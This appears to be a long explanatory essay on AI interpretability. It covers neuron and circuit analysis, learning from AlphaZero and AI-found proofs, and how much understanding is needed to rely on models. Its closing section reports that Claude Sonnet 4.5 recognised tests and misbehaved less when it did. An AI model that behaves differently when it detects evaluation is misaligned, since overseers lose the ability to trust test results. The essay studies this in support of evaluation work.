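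### Tracing one answer at a time

A list of features does not show how a model uses them. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku acted on one another as the model answered individual prompts. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. The model combined the two to get 95.

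The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they captured only part of what the model was doing, and a person might need hours to understand how the model handled a prompt a few dozen words long. The researchers also chose the prompts, probably in part because they looked promising, so the estimate doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of the model's behaviour.

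Researchers can also trace circuits without extracting features first. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of extracted features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The researchers also found small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state in the question about state capitals.

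In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make networks easier to explain by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it, single or double. The model used one neuron to detect a quotation mark, another to register which kind it was, and an attention step to copy the kind to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers switched off everything except this circuit, but it failed when they removed the circuit. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, and they are far less capable than the models people use. Training sparse models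 also doesn't help explain the models that already exist.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata helped persuade the field that neurons were too tangled to study directly. In his essay of 15 October 2026, he argues that this was a mistake.

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image recogniser from 2014, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Then Cammarata looked at the pictures again and noticed that the cats' faces and the car fronts both contain a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes make it less active.

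Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This differs slightly from saying that the neuron simply detects Vs, which would imply that a V drawn on plain paper should activate it as strongly as a cat does. If the neuron detects cats and cars because of their shape, they may still contribute something that the bare V lacks.

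Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence than this one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers had since made for other reasons, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, which would make the smallest versions the most tangled.

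Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires related offshoots as it learns. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it arbitrary. Another apparent mixture, in a different model, fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali. His solution, according to the extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, was that the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali were also "pr" words.

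### What the percentages count

Press reports compare the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023 with the 70% or 90% he can interpret now, but the three figures come from two models and at least two kinds of test.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What a neuron or pole has to do to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Have a short written explanation from which a program can predict its activations well |
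| About 70% (2026) | A random sample of 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Have just one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model | Have one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first and strictest test was a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activation at every word. Only 5,203 explanations scored above 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in activation. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail because GPT-4 had described it badly, and a meaning that was clear to a person did not count unless the predictions matched the neuron's activations closely enough.

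The second figure, reported by Hindustan Times, comes from Cammarata's work on the same model with modern AI tools. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far too small to account for the jump from 1.7% to 70%. Part of the increase is probably due to better tools, and part is due to the easier question. Nobody can say how much each contributed without applying the 2023 test to the new descriptions.

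The third figure counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation in a model like Qwen3-32B. A neuron that responded to recipes when positive and to tennis when negative would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles had one job and were distributed randomly among neurons, about 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. In Cammarata's preliminary audits, about another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and only 2–4% were not yet understood.

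The results also depend on whether the audit includes weak activations, since ignoring them reveals fewer meanings. One neuron fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. For strong activations alone, in the small samples he has examined most closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures. He says he included a score mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against relying on it too heavily.

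### Objections and later tests

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think it significantly changes the big picture. His objection has some merit, because people who try hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. To show that a proposed meaning isn't just a clever invention, someone has to use it to predict what the neuron will do next.

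Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, published on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

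In a harder test, the team switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had estimated from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could possibly repair. These results are much better than anyone had in 2023, and they answer part of Nanda's complaint, since a vague or contrived description would not allow such good predictions. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. With the description "Colorado", it is easy to rule out most random passages, but it might be harder to rule out passages about Utah.

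Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a neuron that usually relates to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others.

They also found that few neurons matter at any one moment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's average error rose by only 2.9%. In the pseudonymous study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this figure excludes one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Bushnaq's warning about average error also applies here, since a 2.9% rise in a good model can mean a considerable loss of ability.

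The same study measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, a person who spent one second on each of those needed would take about four hours to follow the smallest model through one token, and more than three days for the largest.

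Another reply concerns the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that people took up this research partly because models do unexpected things in unforeseen situations. Researchers base a neuron's description on the text on which they have seen it fire. The rare tornado role shows how such a description could be right nearly all the time but wrong in a case that matters.

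Some of the disagreement about whether neurons have single meanings may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

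Facts were spread over many neurons, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model stored it. This weakens the argument that knowledge must be unreadable if it has no single location.

### Labelled parts and an explained whole

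The two best-known interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and six others describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems with more direct practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main aim had long been to understand models' mechanisms fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so catching misbehaviour increasingly requires looking inside them.

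These decisions are weak evidence that the goal is unachievable, because a team can put off a goal when something else is more urgent. As a result of them, though, fewer people with good access to the largest models are working on it directly.

Nanda's most serious objection to Cammarata would hold even if every neuron were labelled correctly. He told Hindustan Times that partial readings make it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might, in combination with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. If each neuron in GPT-2 XL had a correct ten-word label, one person could read all the labels in about 205 hours, or five working weeks. But the same neurons form 47 billion pairs, and spending one second on each pair would take about 1,500 years. A plan could easily involve more than two neurons.

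Most pairs are surely unrelated, and software can pick out the ones that interact strongly. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier over time. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits what its neighbours can be, and thinks that understanding all of a network may be easier than understanding only the parts that worry people. A word like "deception" probably covers many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for in advance. This hope is reasonable, and he presents its strongest form as highly speculative. Unlike a crossword, though, a network isn't guaranteed to have an answer that fits for every part.

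The percentages also leave out a large part of each model, because they cover neurons but not attention layers, which move information from one word to another. In GPT-2 XL, attention layers hold nearly a third of the weights. Even the neurons with the right labels may not contain everything the model has learned about a subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen for their connection with harmful text detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

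Every transistor in the 6502 can be correctly labeled a switch. To learn what the chip does, a student also has to find out how the switches form adders and registers, and how a program uses those. Neuron labels are far more informative, which gives people a much better start than Jonas and Kording had. But Tigges and colleagues mostly predict a neuron's activation from a piece of text. Predicting whether a model will recommend a dangerous dose requires working out how activations produce its answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. People can do that for every sum the modular addition network could be given. They have done it in part for some short prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has done it for a whole language model.

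## Whether people can learn from machines what they cannot work out alone

Schools teach calculus to teenagers, though hardly anyone could have invented it. If machines now contain knowledge that no human has, people might learn it from them as pupils learn from a teacher. They might also use one machine to explain another.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in the network's activations, though its training included no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

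AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, preferring some lines of play to others. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They searched for lists with as little total weight as possible that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. Suppose that at one step three neurons have activations of 5, 2 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 4 in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the others gives the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, which meets the condition at that step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers required the preferred line to score no higher than the rejected lines.

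This produced many candidate concepts. To test whether each was teachable, the researchers took an early saved copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

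The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

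Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect, and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more of the ten would still rise in about one experiment in 18. Schut and colleagues instead tested the average gain per concept and found it statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

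The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness than the small number of players. The early copies of AlphaZero learned less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The players may have learned only to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas for a living.

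In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's new position weakened the enemy king so much that White could later give up the queen and still gain an advantage. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, and could explain another of AlphaZero's moves, for example by noting that it protected a pawn. But Schut and colleagues admit that the puzzles for this concept have no obvious common feature. The players may have understood several of AlphaZero's plans without learning the concept behind them.

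The study also cannot show how common alien concepts are, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidates before any person saw them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected in a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form that the detector misses.

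### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without any words for what they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models need new shared words. Existing words can mislead: researchers who find a "sentiment neuron" tend to assume that it represents what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it may not. A good word also leaves out the right amount of detail, and people can combine it with words they already have.

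One objection is that people can describe anything in the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but reply that the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one, and they could not form the word "houseboat". This reply is sensible, but it concerns only the length of descriptions and gives no reason to think that any machine concept is beyond human understanding.

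Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. A word enters the model as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tried three such words on Gemma, a Google model:

- One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, between 400 and 1,000 words. Gemma had never met these requirements in the test, but with the new word it often did.
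- Another asked for variety. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of being right. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.
- The last one stood for whatever Gemma itself considers a good answer. Asked for an "extremely good" answer in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively, and it gave these answers an average of 3.8 out of 5. Asked for the opposite, it averaged 3.2 and sometimes refused to answer at all.

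The words for length and variety teach human concepts to the machine, so they are not evidence of what people can learn from it. The word for a good answer does convey something from the machine to people, but "effusive, and not a refusal" already describes much of it in ordinary English. The experiments give stronger evidence that the proposal helps people control models than that it helps people understand them.

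### Proofs that machines found

Mathematics offers a better test, because in 2026 AI models settled several famous problems and mathematicians then tried to explain the results.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take several numbers and return the same number of results, each given by a polynomial. It says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. In July, work with the model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three variables, a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For inputs x, y and z, the shortest of its three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the second point, this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required.

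One also has to check that the map keeps neighbouring points apart, which it does if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space around each point, is never zero. A routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a computer check, dated the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

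Doing these calculations does not explain why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the problem the next day in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel. Three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust, far fewer than 1,329, so the cancellation looks like a miracle.

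Tao's account builds on a geometric explanation that others had already found. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its three factors can serve as the linear one, so three different inputs give the same output. But a very slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and it is still clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Neighbouring pairs therefore never give the same cubic, as long as the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. It remains to choose a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

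Someone who has followed this can see that the three points in the check were not special, because almost every output of the map comes from three inputs. She understands the counterexample better than she could from the calculations alone, even though one step is still a calculation.

Matrix multiplication is a harder test because the machine's proof gave no example that people could try. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps. By 2026 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and in October OpenAI published an AI proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is enough. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, reports that the 13-page argument proves the bound without constructing a method that achieves it.

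Outside researchers had published three new versions of the proof by 9 November. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and extended it from the complex numbers to other number systems. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed an explicit method.

Pass generalised a step in OpenAI's proof, and his method resembles a trick in ordinary arithmetic. Since 7 × 5,003 = 35,021, one multiplication gives both 7 × 5 = 35 and 7 × 3 = 21. But 5,003 is longer than 5 or 3, so this saves no work. Pass packs polynomials together so that most of the unwanted terms cancel when he adds up the results, which leaves room for part of another product. With polynomials of ten coefficients, 30 multiplications give 31 complete products and part of a 32nd, while the packed polynomials have only eleven coefficients.

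In general, c multiplications yield c + 2 results, and repeating the trick brings the exponent as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 30 this is about 2.288, already well below the old record. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4. A reader can now see where the number comes from, though the method is useless in practice because it helps only with extremely large grids.

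*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's proof can give an exponent below 9/4. This is good evidence that the three mathematicians understood the machine's method, since they could say what it would do in cases nobody had tried.

People understand OpenAI's next proof much less well. In a long paper released on 24 November, the company argues that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can beat it. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found what may be a second major result in the paper that OpenAI had not announced. By their analysis, circuits that detect whether a list contains a duplicate need a number of logic gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Other specialists have yet to confirm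 this part of the proof. Williams describes the problem as almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Zamir finds the paper hard to follow, and says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result. People can have a proof, and have a computer check part of it, without knowing everything that is in it.

Another sign that people understand an idea is that they can use it on other problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof showed that the number can grow at least as fast as n¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ above zero, but gave no value for δ. According to OpenAI, the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product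 conjecture.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that Bloom credits the AI's discovery of a disproof people had missed to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Number theorists had used these techniques for decades but had not searched long enough in an unlikely direction. They could follow the disproof once they had it.

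These cases favour the optimists, with two reservations. First, a network's weights, unlike a proof, are not written to convince a reader. Tao explained the counterexample, but nobody has explained how Fable came up with it. Second, if machines produce proofs faster than people can digest them, people will understand a shrinking share of mathematics, even if they could understand any given part. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released more than 700 pages on 372 problems, and a few weeks later asked groups of outside experts to examine and explain some of its newer results.

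### Models that explain other models

One person spending ten minutes on each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would need about 25 working years to label them all. Researchers therefore leave most of this work to language models. A program collects passages in which a neuron fires strongly, a model drafts a description from them, and other models test it. The results have improved greatly since GPT-4 labelled these neurons in 2023. With the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues published in November 2026, a model could, 95% of the time, distinguish random text from passages that made a neuron fire.

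Researchers can also ask a model about itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a team trained a new word to make a model give wrong answers, then asked the model what kind of answers the word stood for. Another model, Gemini, summarised the replies, and the summary correctly mentioned that the answers were incorrect. Researchers can check such a description by using it in a prompt in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way.

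### Who understands the explainer?

Someone who asks one large model to explain another is in the same position as the owner of Hayek's imaginary brain machine, because she does not understand the explaining model either. If she asks a third model to explain that one, she will need a fourth to explain the third.

The best reply is that she can check the explanation without understanding where it came from. Tao did not need to know how Fable works to confirm that three points go to the same place. For long proofs, mathematicians use checking programs such as Lean, whose core is small enough for an expert to read, so the regress stops there. People still have to make sure that the program checked the statement they meant.

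A person can check a random sample of the labels. If 1% of the labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons are wrong, testing 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At ten minutes each, that would take about 50 hours. If she finds no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But even a 1% error rate would mean about 3,000 wrong labels, which might include those for the neurons she most needs to know about.

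She also has to do the testing herself, or use a tester whose mistakes are unlikely to match the explainer's. If two similar models learned from similar text, one may write a wrong label and the other approve it for the same reason. Checking an explanation can also be as hard as finding one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that even confirming that a proposed circuit matches a network on every input can take too long. An explainer could avoid this problem by supplying a proof along with the circuit, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks and small ranges of inputs.

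Successfully checking a result does not by itself make a person understand it. She may know for certain that a proof is correct and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

### What a group can understand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists already depend on one another for knowledge they cannot work out alone. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for its result. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

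Understanding is harder to share than knowledge. A physicist can tell a friend how long a particle lasts, and the friend will then know it. But if a computer scientist told the friend that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, the friend still would not understand why. So Hardwig's argument does not show that a group can understand what no member does.

Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2019) distinguishes two accounts of what it means for a group to understand something. On a deflationary account, a group understands something if most or all of its members do. On an inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend only on that of its members. Sven Delarivière's *Collective Understanding* (2020) defends the idea of group understanding by treating understanding as an ability. On this approach, a group could understand a system if its members could together explain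 it and answer new questions about it, even if none of them could do so alone.

Performing a task well together is not enough to show that a group understands its method. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) how a US Navy navigation team lost its gyrocompass and had to do extra arithmetic by hand. The men eventually settled into an efficient way of dividing up the sums, which nobody had planned. Having a good method does not mean that the team could have explained it or said how to change it if one man had left.

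Suppose a thousand researchers each understood one part of a language model and wanted to know whether it would ever recommend a lethal dose of a certain drug. If only a few parts mattered, and they interacted in simple ways, the right experts could explain their parts to each other and work out an answer. Mathematicians use the classification of the finite simple groups in roughly this way. If the answer depended on thousands of parts at once, the researchers could not combine their explanations by talking to each other. So whether a group could understand a large network depends partly on how the network is organised, which nobody yet knows in enough detail.

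A person working with a machine is a kind of group. If the machine shows her which parts of a network matter and she can use this to answer the next question herself, she has learned something about the network. If she has to go back to the machine for every answer, then at most the machine understands the network, and she relies on it much as a patient relies on a doctor.

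## How much understanding is needed to rely on a model

Doctors rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not learn how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still do not know exactly how it steadies a patient's mood. Millions of people have taken metformin for diabetes over more than 70 years, yet scientists still cannot fully explain what it does, according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used aspirin and lithium to argue that doctors can rely on an accurate diagnostic program without knowing how it works.

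### Relying on a track record

London thinks explanations can even do harm, because people who have a plausible mechanism are tempted to skip the tests. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since such heartbeats often come before sudden death. But in a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

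Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this attitude a theory in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). On their view, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a program's result if the program gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. They accept four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks that the program does what its designers intended and agrees with real data
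- tests of whether its results survive changes in the assumptions behind it
- its history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts in the field

They add that a second program that explains the first doesn't remove the need for such evidence, because the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program. They also distinguish believing a diagnosis from acting on it, since a doctor with good reason to believe a diagnosis still has to decide with the patient whether to treat it.

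A track record is weaker evidence against rare mistakes than against common ones. As with the neuron labels, 300 independent tests without a mistake rule out an error rate of one in a hundred with 95% confidence. In general, n such tests rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the tests. This is usually safe with drugs, since next year's patients will have much the same bodies as this year's, but it is less safe with networks. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions, and it did clearly worse on X-rays from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the first two institutions showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's institution almost every time,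 so it could score well partly by recognising where the X-ray came from.

### Knowing the disease or knowing the network

Emily Sullivan doubts that LIME and SHAP give people good simplified models, but she is more hopeful about opaque networks themselves. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that people's understanding of the world through a model is usually limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*.

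One of her examples is a network that learned from about 130,000 photographs to recognise skin cancer roughly as well as dermatologists. Doctors already know that a mole's shape and colour are related to cancer, and they can confirm a diagnosis by examining the tissue. Another network used photographs from a dating site to guess whether people were gay. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation, but the network could have been using hairstyles, glasses or camera angles. Even someone who understood every step inside it would need separate evidence about hormones.

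Sullivan seems right about this, though opacity can hide a bad link. Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial skin-cancer network on photographs of 107 harmless moles, with and without the purple ink that surgeons draw on skin. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the moles without ink and 58 with it. The researchers found this without looking inside the network, but they had to suspect the ink first. A tool that showed what the network was responding to might have revealed a clue that nobody had thought to test.

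### Three kinds of transparency

"Looking inside" can mean several things. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing the algorithm a program follows (functional transparency), knowing how its code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and knowing what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data (run transparency).

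A person can have one of these without the others. Binary search finds a name in a sorted list by going to the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. Programmers have understood this algorithm since the 1940s, yet Java's version had a mistake that went unnoticed for about nine years. It appeared only in lists of more than about a billion entries, where the code added two positions and got a number too large for the space reserved for it. In 1994, correct programs gave wrong answers on some Pentium chips, which divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

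People can have complete run transparency for a trained network, but they mostly lack functional transparency because they don't know the algorithm the network has learned. They therefore lack structural transparency too.

### What a doctor, an auditor and a scientist need

Suppose a hospital uses a network that flags 95% of melanomas and wrongly flags 16% of harmless moles. A doctor using it needs to know how likely a flagged mole is to be cancerous, which depends on how common melanoma is among the moles she checks. In a specialist clinic where one mole in ten is a melanoma, 1,000 moles include 100 melanomas, of which the network flags 95. It also flags 144 of the 900 harmless moles, so about 40% of flagged moles are cancerous. If a family doctor sees one melanoma in every 200 moles, only about 3% of the moles flagged for her are cancerous. Both doctors use the same network, and knowing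 its algorithm would not give either of them these figures.

She also needs to know when to ignore it, for instance when there is ink on the skin, and she needs enough skill to notice a strange answer. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, warn that people's results can improve with a machine's help while their own grasp of the task gets worse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this among Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

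An auditor has to find out which patients the network fails. Suppose it is right about 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs, but only 200 of these show dark skin. It could be right about 9,408 of the other 9,800 and only 92 of the 200, which is worse than tossing a coin. To discover this, the auditor needs the test data sorted by group but doesn't need to know the algorithm. If a patient has been harmed, the auditor also needs structural and run transparency, to check which version of the program the hospital was using, what image went in, and whether anything altered the image on the way. The auditor may also want to know what the network responds to, to help choose further tests.

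A scientist who hopes to learn something new about melanoma needs functional transparency, at least for the part of the network that interests him. High accuracy shows only that the photographs contain the information the network needs. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a network on photographs of the retina. Given one man's retina and one woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye specialists had not known that such photographs reveal a person's sex. The specialists learned from this result that there was a difference to look for, but not what it was. Once the scientist has found the pattern, he still has to show that it comes from the disease and not from the way people take photographs, which is Sullivan's problem.

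Rudin would ask all three whether a model that people can read would work as well. If so, the hospital has little reason to use the opaque network.

### When a model can recognise a test

The skin network cannot tell whether a photograph comes from a trial or from a patient, but some systems can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this. Researchers didn't need to read the software either, because they exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, where the software could not recognise that it was being tested.

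Such tests are harder to design for a language model, because it may recognise that it is being tested. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind report that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activation associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

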